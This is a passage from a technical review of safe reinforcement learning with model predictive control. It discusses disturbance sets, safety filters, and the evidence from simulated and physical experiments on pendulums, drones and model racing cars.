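Comparing predictions with measurements doesn't always reveal such a fault. The learner computes the trolley's disturbance as $x_{k+1}-x_k-u_k$, so a constant error in both measured positions cancels out. The recorded disturbances then look normal even as the trolley leaves its permitted stretch of rail.

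A change in the machine can make old data misleading. After 100 measurements at one point, the trolley's GP band was $\pm0.01$. Suppose a worn wheel then shifts the true error by 0.05. The GP effectively averages old and new measurements, so after 100 more, its prediction has moved only about halfway to the new value, while its band has narrowed to about $\pm0.007$. The true value has been outside the band since the shift. With set-membership identification, such a change may leave no parameter value that fits all the data, which at least alerts the engineer.

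The planner also enforces only the constraints it is given. If those cover only position and motor force, the controller may overheat the motor by reversing it fifty times a second, or hit a toolbox that someone left at position 0.8 on the rail. An objective that rewards uncertainty can increase this risk because it sends the machine to places it has never been.

Control engineers can handle some of these hazards separately, using end stops, temperature cut-offs and a second sensor. A robust controller can also raise an alarm whenever a prediction error falls outside $\mathbb{W}$. Such an error means some assumption is wrong, but the alarm may come too late to prevent the first violation.

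### The price of caution

Enlarging the disturbance set to protect against all these uncertainties leaves the controller less room to act. *Data-based Low-conservative Nonlinear Safe Control Learning* (2026) reports that all the algorithms it tested performed worse as the assumed disturbance grew. The controllers had to work for every disturbance sequence within the bound, although the data came from only one.

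Defenders of robust MPC reply that learning reduces this conservatism. *Learning-based Rigid Tube Model Predictive Control*, for example, shrinks a cautious disturbance set. This works well when data from safe states also describe the forbidden ones. If the engineer assumes a wind of up to 0.3, the trolley's next planned position must stay within 0.7. But if the wind is the same everywhere, measurements taken near the middle can later extend this limit towards 0.9.

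A dip in the rail at 0.85 is a harder case, because measurements near the middle reveal little about it. If the assumed error at the dip is too large, the planner rules out the trial that could show it is too large. A Gaussian process lets the learner approach the dip gradually, but only as long as measurements at one position reduce the uncertainty at the next.

Less conservative calculations can take too long. For a linear system, the engineer can add up the worst effect of each disturbance separately, but in a nonlinear system the effect of one gust depends on the others. Even if the planner considered only the strongest gust in either direction at each step, a 25-step plan would have $2^{25}$, or about 34 million, possible sequences. The planner for the cart and pole has a fiftieth of a second. Robust planners therefore enclose the possible states in simpler sets, such as SafeMPC's ellipsoids.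 Zanon and Gros chose a linear model partly because robust nonlinear MPC typically requires a prohibitive amount of computation, and some conservatism remains even with a linear model.

### Worst-case or weaker guarantees

Because of these drawbacks, some researchers prefer to allow a small risk. Suppose the wind on the trolley's rail is normally at most 0.1, but one gust in 100,000 reaches 0.6, which is more than the motor can counter. A worst-case guarantee is then impossible, but a controller designed for 0.1 would meet no such gust in about 99% of 1,000-step runs. *Data-Driven Stochastic Control* (Lavaei, 2025) reports a similar case. No controller could keep the system safe against every disturbance within the bounds, but a probabilistic analysis produced one with a quantified chance of staying safe.

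*Robust Model Predictive Control via Scenario Optimization* (Calafiore and Fagiano, 2012) presents a probabilistic version of MPC for linear systems with uncertain parameters. The planner draws random samples of the parameters and disturbances and looks for a plan that works for all of them. The optimisation stays convex however the uncertain parameters enter the model, and its difficulty doesn't depend on their number. But the guarantee covers each step separately, not the whole run.

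*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* limits the expected cost instead of the worst case. It criticises earlier methods for tightening their constraints too much, and MPC for solving an optimisation problem at every step. Its limit is still open to Koller and colleagues' objection that an average permits large and frequent violations.

How much risk is acceptable depends on how serious a violation would be. Fiedler and colleagues give the example of a robot whose crash causes no damage and only ends the experiment. A few crashes may then be worthwhile, because bolder exploration can lead to a better policy. They reserve the strict requirement for cases such as a crash that destroys the robot or a treatment that harms a patient.

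The strongest argument for the worst-case approach is that it makes the critical assumption explicit. If the trolley ends up at 1.1, the engineer can see from the log that a gust reached 0.2, above the assumed maximum of 0.1, and knows what to correct. The argument is weaker for GP methods, since nobody can look up a norm bound in a data sheet. Fiedler and colleagues conclude that safety should rest only on assumptions that practitioners can interpret and consider reliable.

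A weaker guarantee may still need strong assumptions. The expected-cost theorem in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* requires a known norm bound, a safe initial policy and Gaussian noise. The sampled reachable sets of Prajapat and colleagues need the same kind of norm bound for a guarantee that covers the whole trajectory. An engineer who doesn't trust the norm bound would therefore still have to rely on it after switching to the expected-cost guarantee.

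## What simulation experiments found

*On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) points out that a learner that trains only in a simulator does not need safe exploration, because a simulated crash damages nothing. In the experiments in this section, however, the researchers treat the simulated machine as if it were real, give the learner limited knowledge of it and check whether the learner breaks a constraint. These experiments can show whether an algorithm works when its assumptions hold and what happens when the researchers deliberately break one. Because the researchers wrote the simulated machine's equations themselves, the experiments cannot show that the assumptions hold for a real machine.

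### How far ahead SafeMPC should plan

Koller and colleagues first tested SafeMPC on an inverted pendulum half a metre long. Its motor is too weak to recover it once it has tilted too far. The planner had 25 measurements from inside the safe set and the wrong prior model described earlier, which had no friction and too little mass. Koller and colleagues then compared safety trajectories of one to five steps, measuring the mutual information between the data and the unknown model error, or how much the data reduce uncertainty about that error.

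In one experiment, each of 300 trials could start with the pendulum in any state, which is rarely possible on a real machine. The planner chose the state and torque with the most uncertain outcome, provided that it could find a safe plan from there back to the safe set. One-step plans kept the pendulum within one step of the safe set, and the information gained soon levelled off. Four-step plans gave the most information.

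Longer plans gathered less information at first because, as in the trolley example, their last ellipsoid is often too large to fit inside the safe set while the model is poor. They overtook the shorter plans as data accumulated. Koller and colleagues suggest lengthening the horizon during the run, whenever the information gained at the current length levels off.

The other experiment ran for 200 steps without resets. A safety horizon of four steps was again best, and five steps was slightly worse. After 50 steps, three-step and four-step plans had gathered similar amounts of information, but by step 200 the four-step plans were well ahead. Adding a five-step performance trajectory increased the information gathered for every safety horizon except one step. The pendulum's only state constraint was the requirement to return to the safe set, so these experiments measure learning speed and give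 little evidence of how often SafeMPC would break a constraint.

### Failures on the cart and pole

The cart-pole experiment counted failures. The cart had to move from position $-2$ to 2.6 on a rail that ended at 3, without the pole falling. SafeMPC started without any measurements and updated its model after each episode of 50 steps. Koller and colleagues ran eight episodes and repeated the experiment six times, for a total of 48 rollouts per setting.

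The experiments compared SafeMPC, using a two-step safety trajectory, with a chance-constrained MPC controller. The chance-constrained controller planned only the performance trajectory and required the constraints to hold with a chosen probability, which it calculated approximately. It had no terminal set or backup plan. The costs in the table are for the last episode and include only successful rollouts.

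| Performance horizon | Chance-constrained MPC: failures | Cost | SafeMPC: failures | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | 87.5% (42 of 48) | 282 | 0 | over 1,000 |
| 10 steps | 10.4% (5 of 48) | 164 | 0 | 661 |
| 15 steps | 18.7% (9 of 48) | 153 | 0 | 163 |

With a planning horizon of five steps, the chance-constrained controller could not account for the later consequences of its actions. With 15 steps, the problem seems to have been that the optimiser sometimes found no valid plan and the controller had no backup plan.

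The cost is based on the squared distance to the goal, summed over the episode. The paper's formula also multiplies this sum by 0.1, but the reported costs make sense only without that factor, because with it even a cart that spent the whole episode at the far end of the rail would have a cost of only about 810. Without the factor, a cart that never left its starting position would have a cost of about 1,080, so SafeMPC with a performance horizon of five steps may have avoided failure largely by hardly moving. With no performance trajectory, it found no reasonable strategy.

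With a safety trajectory of one or two steps, performance improved fairly steadily from episode to episode, but with three or four it fluctuated. Koller and colleagues suspect that longer safety trajectories allow more aggressive manoeuvres, after which the controller has to spend time recovering.

Zero failures in 48 rollouts does not mean that the failure rate is zero. If the rollouts are independent and each fails with probability $p$, the chance of seeing no failure is $(1-p)^{48}$. This is still 5% when

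$$p=1-0.05^{1/48}\approx 0.06,$$

so the result is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 6%. The rollouts aren't really independent, because the eight episodes of a repetition share one growing data set. Counting only the six repetitions as independent, up to 39% of them could contain a failure.

The comparison with the chance-constrained controller is more convincing at a horizon of 15 steps than at 10. If both controllers were equally likely to fail, there would be about a 0.1% chance that all nine failures at 15 steps came from the chance-constrained controller, and about a 3% chance that all five failures at 10 steps did. Both calculations again treat the rollouts as independent.

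In the cart and pole experiment too, Koller and colleagues designed the backup controller from the true equations and fixed $\beta$ at 2, so the absence of failures is not a test of the safety theorem.

### Learning the shape of the disturbance set

Zanon and Gros used simulations to test whether reinforcement learning can fit the disturbance set to the task. Their simpler system had two state variables, position and speed, each limited to between $-1$ and $1$. The true disturbances filled a regular octagon, but the learned set could have only four sides. The run lasted 200 steps and included no deliberate exploration.

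The target position was initially $-1$, and the learner tightened its cautious initial set where this helped most, which reduced the margins and enlarged the terminal set. At step 25, the target moved to the opposite limit. Nothing changed until step 34, when the plan reached the tightened limit on that side. The learner then reshaped the set to fit the octagon more closely in the direction that now mattered. This reduced the long-run margin by about 0.019, so the system could operate closer to its target by almost 2% of the centre-to-limit distance. In another run, the learner also adjusted the feedback gain, which reduced the margins and improved performance further.

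The second simulation modeled an evaporator, which concentrates a liquid by boiling off part of it. The controller set the steam pressure and the flow of cooling water. The product's concentration had to be at least 25, and the cheapest steady operation was exactly at this limit, so any unnecessary margin cost money. The flow, concentration and temperature of the incoming liquid varied at random, as did the temperature of the cooling water. The planner used a linear model of this nonlinear process.

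Over 10,000 samples, the learned disturbance set grew overall but fitted one corner of the observed errors better. This change and a new feedback gain moved the terminal set towards the optimal operating point. The parameters had stopped changing by the end of the run, which suggests learning had converged.

Both simulations support the earlier point that the smallest disturbance set is not always the best. They are weaker evidence about safety because Zanon and Gros report no failure rate for their method or a baseline.

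### A filter for a pendulum and a drone

Wabersich and Zeilinger tested their predictive safety filter on a pendulum that had to swing up from hanging straight down (0 degrees) to standing upright (180 degrees) without passing 190 degrees. The learner applied full torque in one direction, then in the other, then none, and it learned the two switching times over 120 episodes. Without the filter, it swung the pendulum up after some episodes but exceeded the angle limits by a wide margin.

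The filter began with 10 measurements taken near the hanging position. Each of its plans had to end within 30 degrees of that position, at low speed, after at most one second. The result was safe but cautious, and the learner did not achieve the full swing-up. Wabersich and Zeilinger then gave the filter the 18,000 measurements from this first experiment and repeated the learning. This time the filter allowed much bolder movements, including a complete swing-up. Both experiments required a 95% probability of safety, so the difference came from the additional data.

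The larger test was a simulated quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, whose full model has 12 state variables. The filter used a simplified model with 10 state variables, estimated from flights at a safe altitude. The drone started 3.5 metres up and had to approach a landing position 0.2 metres up without going below 0.175 metres or moving vertically faster than 1 metre per second. The backup was to climb above 1.5 metres.

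Without the filter, the drone hit the ground many times in 240 episodes and also broke the speed limit. With the filter, it met the constraints in all 240. The learner received a heavy penalty for every correction the filter made, and its best policy needed no corrections.

The required probability of safety was 90%. This probability is a degree of belief about the model of one particular drone, so 240 safe episodes with that drone count as only one test of it. A better test would repeat the experiment on many simulated drones with different masses and motors.

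### Learning the terminal set as well

In the SafeMPC experiments and in Wabersich and Zeilinger's, the researchers supplied the terminal set, whereas in *Reinforcement Learning with Ensemble Model Predictive Safety Certification* (Gronauer, Haider and colleagues, 2024), the program learns it. The filter uses five neural networks, each trained to predict the next state and its uncertainty. It accepts an action only if it finds a plan for which the tubes predicted by all five networks stay within the constraints and end in the terminal set. This set is the convex hull of states from which the planner found a valid plan in an earlier phase of training, so it grows as the learner explores.

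Before training, a simple safe controller collected 8,000 measurements, which would take less than three minutes at 50 measurements a second. Gronauer and colleagues then compared the method with five other safe reinforcement learning algorithms on four tasks: a pendulum, a cart-pole system, a two-jointed arm and a drone. They ran every experiment with five random seeds and reported the best settings they found for each algorithm.

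In most comparisons, violations were far less frequent with the filter than with the other algorithms, though one other algorithm did about as well on the drone. The filter did not eliminate violations, but adding a rough physical model, with parameters that were wrong by 20%, reduced them by about another factor of ten without hurting performance. The pendulum then had none and the drone almost none.

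The remaining violations were to be expected, because the safety argument holds only if the ensemble captures the real trajectory, and neural networks can be wrong where they have little data. The learned terminal set is also an approximation, since a state between two safe states may be unsafe. The cart-pole task was especially hard because the upright position is unstable, so as the terminal set grows, the system soon reaches states from which the controller can't yet recover it.

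The planner also sometimes failed to find a valid plan. It failed in at most 2% of steps on most tasks, but in about 39% of steps in the worst case on the two-jointed arm. When it failed, the program followed its last valid plan, and after repeated failures it replaced the strict constraints with penalties.

In a separate test on the pendulum, Gronauer and colleagues tried 54 combinations of settings. Larger ensembles reduced violations because an action counted as safe only if it was safe under every network's predictions. Letting the terminal set grow more slowly also reduced violations but lowered the reward. Longer planning horizons made learning faster but less safe, and computing time grows with the cube of the horizon. To keep planning manageable, the researchers used small networks and constrained at most two state variables.

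### A drifting car

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (Zhou, Zarrouki and colleagues, 2025) applied a simpler filter to a simulated car drifting around a bend with its rear tyres at the limit of their grip. The learner adjusted the path's curvature and the assumed road friction. The filter corrected the curvature so that the predicted path stayed within 1.5 metres of the reference, and a separate MPC controller drove the car. The filter had no disturbance set, tightened constraints or terminal set, so robust MPC's guarantees do not apply to it.

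Training lasted up to 3,000 episodes of 18 seconds each. Compared with the same learner without the filter, the finished system had a 26.0% smaller average distance from the path and a 41.7% smaller average heading error, but slightly larger errors in speed and rate of turn. Training with the filter took 19 hours and 15 minutes, about 15% longer than the 16 hours and 43 minutes without it, though the learner needed fewer episodes to reach comparable performance.

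The filter did not make early training safe. Although it corrected the learner heavily, some episodes ended early because the car drifted 5 metres from the path. Zhou and colleagues do not report how often this happened. They suggest removing the filter after sufficient training to save computing time, but this would be risky on an unfamiliar road. Even with the filter, the car's typical distance from the path was two to three times as large on three new tracks as on the training track.

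### What safety cost and what remains untested

In these simulations, how much the safety guarantees reduced performance depended heavily on how well the planner could predict. With a performance horizon of 15 steps, SafeMPC's final cost was about 7% higher than that of the chance-constrained controller, but with 10 steps it was four times as high. Wabersich and Zeilinger's filter prevented the swing-up when it had little data and allowed it when it had more. In the drifting-car simulation, the filter even improved path tracking, because its corrections kept the learner away from bad actions.

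*Approximating Safety Feedback Without a Safety Oracle via Model Predictive Control* (2025) offers a more direct comparison, averaged over 10 random seeds. PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, reached a final reward of 959 but broke a constraint in 4.6% of training episodes. Adding a filter with perfect knowledge of which actions were safe eliminated the violations but lowered the reward by about 18%, to 782. The paper's own method, which used MPC to approximate that knowledge, also had no violations and achieved a higher reward than the perfect filter. However, it interrupted the learner much more often early in training, and the paper suggests that it conservatively narrows the range of states explored. Approximate safety checks therefore do not necessarily lower the reward, but their caution may lead to more interrupted trials and less varied data.

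The studies are much less informative about rare failures. Showing with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below 1% takes 299 independent runs without a failure, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000. Simulators make that many runs practical, but the largest number of failure-free episodes reported here is 240, all on one drone.

Most of the tests that deliberately broke an assumption used an inaccurate prior model, with a mass that was too low or parameters that were 20% off. None of the studies reports a test with a gust beyond the assumed bound, a drifting position sensor or a machine that wears out during training. These conditions would be easy to simulate, and testing them would show whether the controller recovers after its guarantee fails or, like the trolley on the humped rail, keeps moving further outside its limits.

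## What experiments on physical systems found

A real machine has delays, sensor errors and friction that its equations leave out, so experiments on hardware test assumptions that are built into a simulation. They can show whether learning is safe only if the learner trains on the machine itself. In the drone study below, the learner trained in a simulator, and the drone flew the finished policies. In other studies, learners trained on model cars and a laboratory rig, but mostly with weaker guarantees than robust MPC offers, or with none.

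### A drone policy trained in simulation

A learner that meets its safety filter only after training may keep proposing actions that the filter has to correct, which makes the machine jerk back and forth. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, tested whether including the filter in training prevents this. They trained PPO policies with every combination of these changes:

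- The filter corrects every action during training.
- The learner loses reward in proportion to the squared size of each correction.
- Each episode starts in a state from which the filter can find a valid plan.

The experiments used a Crazyflie 2.0, a palm-sized quadrotor, and the first tests took place in simulation. The drone had to fly a figure-eight in five seconds. The path extended slightly beyond the position limits, so following it perfectly would have violated them.

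Without any of the changes, 82.8% of training steps violated a constraint. A penalty for violations reduced this to 67.0% at best, while all three changes together reduced it to 0.22%. The first two figures are high partly because episodes continued after a violation. The drone took 50 steps a second, so even 0.22% is an average of one violating step every nine seconds.

Every policy then flew with the filter in a final simulated test, and none violated a constraint. The best policy trained with the filter earned 7.3% more reward than the one trained without any changes or penalties, but only 2.0% more than the best policy trained with a penalty for violations. The main advantage of training with the filter was smoother flight, since it reduced the rate of change of the motor commands by up to 75%.

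When Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues removed the filter for the final test, all the policies violated constraints, including those that had learned to avoid the filter's corrections. This is evidence against Zhou and colleagues' suggestion that the filter on their drifting car could be removed after enough training.

The filter made each training step take five times as long, because it had to solve a planning problem. But with the filter and safe starts, the learner needed only 40% as many steps, and so 40% of the flying time, to reach a reward of 200 out of a possible 250. Total computing time about doubled, but the shorter flying time would make this worthwhile on a real drone. In a more detailed simulator that also ran the drone's own software, steps without the filter were only 13% faster.

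Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues trained the policies for the real drone in this second simulator, randomly varying the dynamics and adding noise to prepare them for reality. They flew five policies, three trained with the filter and two without, five times each. Every flight lasted 15 seconds and used the filter. Training with the filter increased the reward by up to 20% and reduced the rate of change of the commands by up to 35%, compared with the policy trained with neither the filter nor a penalty. Compared with the policy trained with a penalty for violations, the reward was at most 1.5% higher and the commands changed 7% faster, so a simple penalty was almost as good in this easier task.

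The flights show that a policy can learn in simulation to work well with a filter on a real drone. They provide little evidence about safe exploration, because the drone did not learn during them. Five flights per policy are also too few to measure a failure rate. Even if none of the five had a violation, the true rate could be as high as 45%, by the same calculation as for SafeMPC's rollouts.

### The filter in the theorem and the filter on the drone

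Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues built their filter on a robust nonlinear MPC method whose worst-case guarantee requires a disturbance set that contains every model error. The largest error measured on the real drone was 0.1267, but there were many outliers, so they sized the set using the mean error plus three standard deviations, which was 0.0515. The set therefore excluded errors they had already observed and did not meet even Zanon and Gros's minimum requirement that it contain all past errors.

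If the errors were independent and normally distributed, about 0.13% of them would exceed a bound three standard deviations above the mean, and the chance of at least one larger error in a 375-step flight would be about 40%. The real figure is probably higher because there are so many outliers. Without any assumption about the shape of the distribution, the bound guarantees only that at most 10% of errors exceed it.

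The larger bound would have been safer, but it would have made the margins about 2.5 times as wide. The drone had to stay within 0.95 metres of the centre and tilt by at most 0.25 radians (about 14 degrees), so with the wider margins the filter might often have found no plan.

The filter's model of the real drone also came from flights without the filter. This is reasonable for a small drone in a laboratory, but on a machine where a crash is expensive, collecting data this way would risk the crashes that the filter is supposed to prevent.

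Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues also departed from the theorem by softening the state constraints, so that the filter could exceed a limit with a penalty. They needed soft constraints to run the real flights successfully, and they attribute the remaining violations in simulated training to the softening.

The trolley shows how a soft constraint can fail. At $x=0.7$, the learner proposes 0.4 and a strict filter applies 0.2, because the next planned position must stay within 0.9. A soft filter could instead minimise

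$$(u-0.4)^2+\rho\,\max(0,\;0.7+u-0.9).$$

With $\rho=0.1$, it applies 0.35, which takes the planned position to 1.05, past even the real limit. With $\rho=0.4$ or more, it applies 0.2, as the strict filter does. If the penalty grows only with the square of the excess, no finite weight makes it match the strict filter. With a weight of 9, for example, it applies 0.22, and a gust of 0.1 then takes the trolley to 1.02.

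The drone's filter used both a linear and a squared penalty, so its soft constraints could in principle have matched strict ones. Such a filter stays within its limits if it starts with a valid plan, the linear weight is large enough, the disturbance set is correct and the solver finds the best plan. Violations occurred during training, so at least one of these conditions did not hold.

### Learning to drive behind an MPC filter

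In an earlier experiment, Tearle, Wabersich and colleagues ran a half-trained policy on a 1:28-scale remote-controlled car, on a track 80 centimetres wide. *A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control* (2021) describes this as the first experimental demonstration of a predictive safety filter on a complex, highly dynamic nonlinear system.

A neural network learned to drive the car by imitating an expert MPC controller, without a reward. The network first drove several laps with the filter in place. The expert then computed the action it would have taken in each state the car had visited, and the network trained on these actions before driving again. Because the expert's actions were computed after the laps, it could use a longer horizon than would be possible in real time. The network did not deliberately explore, but its early mistakes took the car to states that the expert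 would have avoided.

In the first round, the network steered to cut corners, and the filter intervened repeatedly. After a few rounds, the car followed a line close to the expert's with almost no major corrections from the filter. In a separate test, a person driving the car with a joystick deliberately swerved towards the wall, and the filter kept the car on the track throughout the recorded lap. Tearle and colleagues do not report the number of violations during training.

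The filter had no formal robust guarantee. It planned 60 steps (0.75 seconds) ahead using a detailed model of the car and its tyre forces, but it had no disturbance set and did not tighten the constraints. The track limits and terminal constraint were soft.

The terminal set contained states in which the car was close to the centre line and near a steady speed. From there, a feedback controller could keep it on a track of constant curvature. The proof does not cover the points where straights and bends meet on real tracks. Tearle and colleagues judged the set adequate in practice because the controller compensated well for these changes in curvature.

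A search from 1,000 random starting points found no state from which the car would leave the terminal set. This is good evidence that the car stays in the set, but such a search can miss a counterexample in a nonlinear system.

### Reinforcement learning on a racing car

*Drive Fast, Learn Faster* (Hildisch, Ghignone and colleagues, 2025) describes reinforcement learning on a physical car, a 1:10 scale F1TENTH racing car, without any training in simulation. A conventional base controller steered the car along a planned racing line, and the learner added corrections of up to 0.15 radians to the steering and between $-0.5$ and 2 metres per second to the speed.

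The study's safety filter does not use MPC. It returns control to the base controller when the car's heading differs from the direction of the racing line by more than a threshold, or when the car crosses the edge of the track. The learner gets control back one second after the car has returned to within 10 centimetres of the racing line. The threshold rises after each successful lap and falls after each boundary violation.

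This rule has no formal guarantee, because it does not predict whether the car can stay on the track. It is meant to stop the car from leaving the track at a steep angle towards the barriers, so that the base controller has time to recover it. This is reasonable because there is a run-off area, so crossing the painted edge does not damage the car.

Training lasted as long as one battery, between 20 and 33 minutes. Hildisch and colleagues then let the learned policy drive until it had completed 20 laps without a violation. They repeated the training three times for each combination of track and tyres. The violations in the table are the totals for the three policies:

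| Track and tyres | Base controller: best lap | Violations | With learned corrections: best lap | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First track, high grip | 10.41 s | 0 | 9.26 s | 2 |
| First track, low grip | 12.93 s | 0 | 12.23 s | 1 |
| Second track, high grip | 8.55 s | 0 | 7.57 s | 6 |

The learned corrections made the best laps between 5% and 11.5% faster. They also led to nine violations in 180 clean laps, mostly slight corner clipping, while the base controller had none in 60. These figures describe driving after training, so they do not measure how safe the learning was.

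The policies were also sensitive to a change of track. When Hildisch and colleagues moved the three policies from the first track to the second without further training, two crossed the boundaries so often that the researchers had to stop the test. After training for one more battery on the new track, all three completed it, with four violations in total.

An end-to-end version that learned without a base controller needed 82 minutes of driving to beat the base controller's average lap time by 5%, and it crossed the boundary four times in the test afterwards. The base controller therefore saved about an hour of training and also provided a way back to the racing line.

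Hildisch and colleagues also tested an ordinary MPC controller, and its best laps were slower than the base controller's on both tracks. They did not combine MPC with the learner because they expected MPC's constraints to conflict with learning near the car's limits. But they suggested that a model-based safety filter, such as Tearle and colleagues', could reduce boundary violations during training.

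Hildisch and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with a more cautious safety mechanism than theirs. Its supervisor was designed to keep the car in a *viability kernel*, a set of states from which it can always avoid a crash. That car learned to drive in 10 minutes, but it had a speed limit of 2 metres per second and had to pause every 20 steps to update its policy. Hildisch and colleagues' car had no speed limit and exceeded 6.5 metres per second. The experiments differ in too many ways to attribute the gap in speed to the safety mechanism alone.

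### Sampled models in simulation and on a car

*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* includes simulated tests and learning on a physical car. In the simulated tests with Gaussian processes, the learner had to swing up a pendulum and a cart-pole system while keeping a total cost below a limit. It required its policy to meet the limit under each of the 30 sampled models, and the paper reports no violations in five repetitions of each task. A version that ignored the model's uncertainty and checked only the average prediction broke the limit in both tasks.

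The theorem requires each sampled function to stay fixed, but the main simulated tests drew a new random prediction at every step. A separate comparison suggests this made little difference. The version with fixed functions also had no violations. A third version, which drew new functions from the updated model before each episode, had small violations on the cart-pole system.

A remote-controlled racing car had to reach a target behind an obstacle made of tyres. The program adjusted the steering and speed 60 times a second. To allow for delays in the motor and the cameras, it used a window of past measurements and actions, which gave the model 45 inputs. A Gaussian process was impractical with that many inputs, so the program used five neural networks instead.

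A safe but suboptimal policy first collected 25,000 measurements on the real car, about seven minutes of driving. The learner trained on these data and then continued on the car for 75 episodes. The researchers repeated this experiment with three random seeds. The learner improved on the initial policy, and its reported cost stayed within the limit throughout. A version that used only the average of the networks' cost estimates had higher costs.

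The cost was the kinetic energy that the car lost in collisions with the tyres, and the limit of 15 per episode allowed minor contacts. The published curves are averages over the three repetitions, so a single episode could have exceeded the limit even where the average did not. According to the paper, its theorems do not carry over to the version with neural networks, so the experiments had no formal guarantee, even on the expected cost.

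Someone also had to put the car back at the start after every episode, which the paper describes as a practical obstacle. Robust MPC's theorem does not require resets, but a learner that is never reset has to stay safe without outside help.

### A safe set computed before training

Planning at every step may take too long for a fast machine. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Ideas from Model Predictive Control*, Schäfer, Rehrl and colleagues (2026) therefore do the planning in advance. They use MPC and a mathematical model of the machine to compute all combinations of states and actions from which the constraints can still be met. During training, a filter replaces any action outside this set with one inside it.

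For the trolley with a wind of up to 0.1, this set consists of all pairs with

$$|x+u|\le 0.9,\qquad |u|\le 0.5.$$

At $x=0.7$, the filter only has to check that the proposed input is between $-0.5$ and 0.2. It doesn't need to solve a planning problem.

Schäfer and colleagues count a state as unsafe if it violates a constraint or if a later violation has become inevitable, as when a cart is still on its rail but can no longer stop before the end. They tested the method on a nonlinear laboratory rig with one degree of freedom, meaning it can move in only one way, such as turning about an axle. The learner trained on the rig itself, and they report that exploration succeeded and the policy converged.

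This is the clearest recent example here of MPC protecting a reinforcement learner while it trains on hardware. The formal guarantee applies to the mathematical model, and it carries over to the rig only if the safe set leaves enough margin for the difference between the model and the rig. For example, a safe set computed for a trolley without wind would leave no margin for wind, the same flaw as in a planner without tightened constraints.

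A small rig also suits this approach because its safe set can be stored as a table. With 100 values for each variable, a rig described by its angle, speed and motor input needs a million entries. A drone with 12 state variables and four motor inputs would need $10^{32}$, so the engineer would have to describe the set more compactly or plan during the flight instead.

### Earlier flights, a data centre and industrial use

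Robust MPC with a learned model was tested on hardware well before these studies. In 2012, Patrick Bouffard, Anil Aswani and Claire Tomlin ran the learning-based MPC of Aswani and colleagues on board a quadrotor. The drone updated its model in flight, which improved its response, and it caught a thrown ball in a demonstration. Of the learning methods tested on hardware here, this one is most closely connected to a robust guarantee, through the worst-case theorem described earlier. But the theorem covers a real flight only if the assumed disturbance set contains every error that occurs, including errors in estimating the drone's state.

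Google's trial in a data centre, which Nevena Lazic and colleagues described in 2018, was closer to industrial practice. Their program explored on the live cooling system for a few hours, varying the controls at random within a range judged safe. It then used MPC with the learned model to regulate the temperature and airflow on the server floor.

Limiting the controls to a safe range is much simpler than computing a tube, and for some machines it is enough. Suppose a system returns halfway to its target in each step by itself:

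$$x^+=0.5x+u+w,\qquad |u|\le 0.4,\quad |w|\le 0.1.$$

A state that starts within 1 of the target stays within 1 whatever inputs the learner chooses, because $0.5\times1+0.4+0.1=1$. The trolley does not tend to return to the middle by itself, so a steady wind of 0.1 can push it from there to the limit in ten steps even with the motor off. Restricting the inputs therefore gives a robust guarantee only if the engineer knows how strongly the system settles by itself and how large the disturbances can be. The data-centre trial relied on a judgement about the safe range and had no formal robust guarantee.

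Dawood's *Predictive Safety in Reinforcement Learning From MPC-Guidance to Learned Regulators* identifies three obstacles to reinforcement learning on robots: exploration is unstable when rewards are rare or delayed, it can damage the robot and its surroundings, and it requires a lot of interaction with the environment. To address these, Dawood combines MPC with predicted safety signals that guide the exploration.

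A search for industrial applications from 2025 and 2026 found none in which a controller learned on the working plant under a formal worst-case guarantee, though companies may use such controllers without publishing the details. There is therefore no public operating record from which to judge how often the assumed disturbance sets are too small, or how much the extra margins reduce production.
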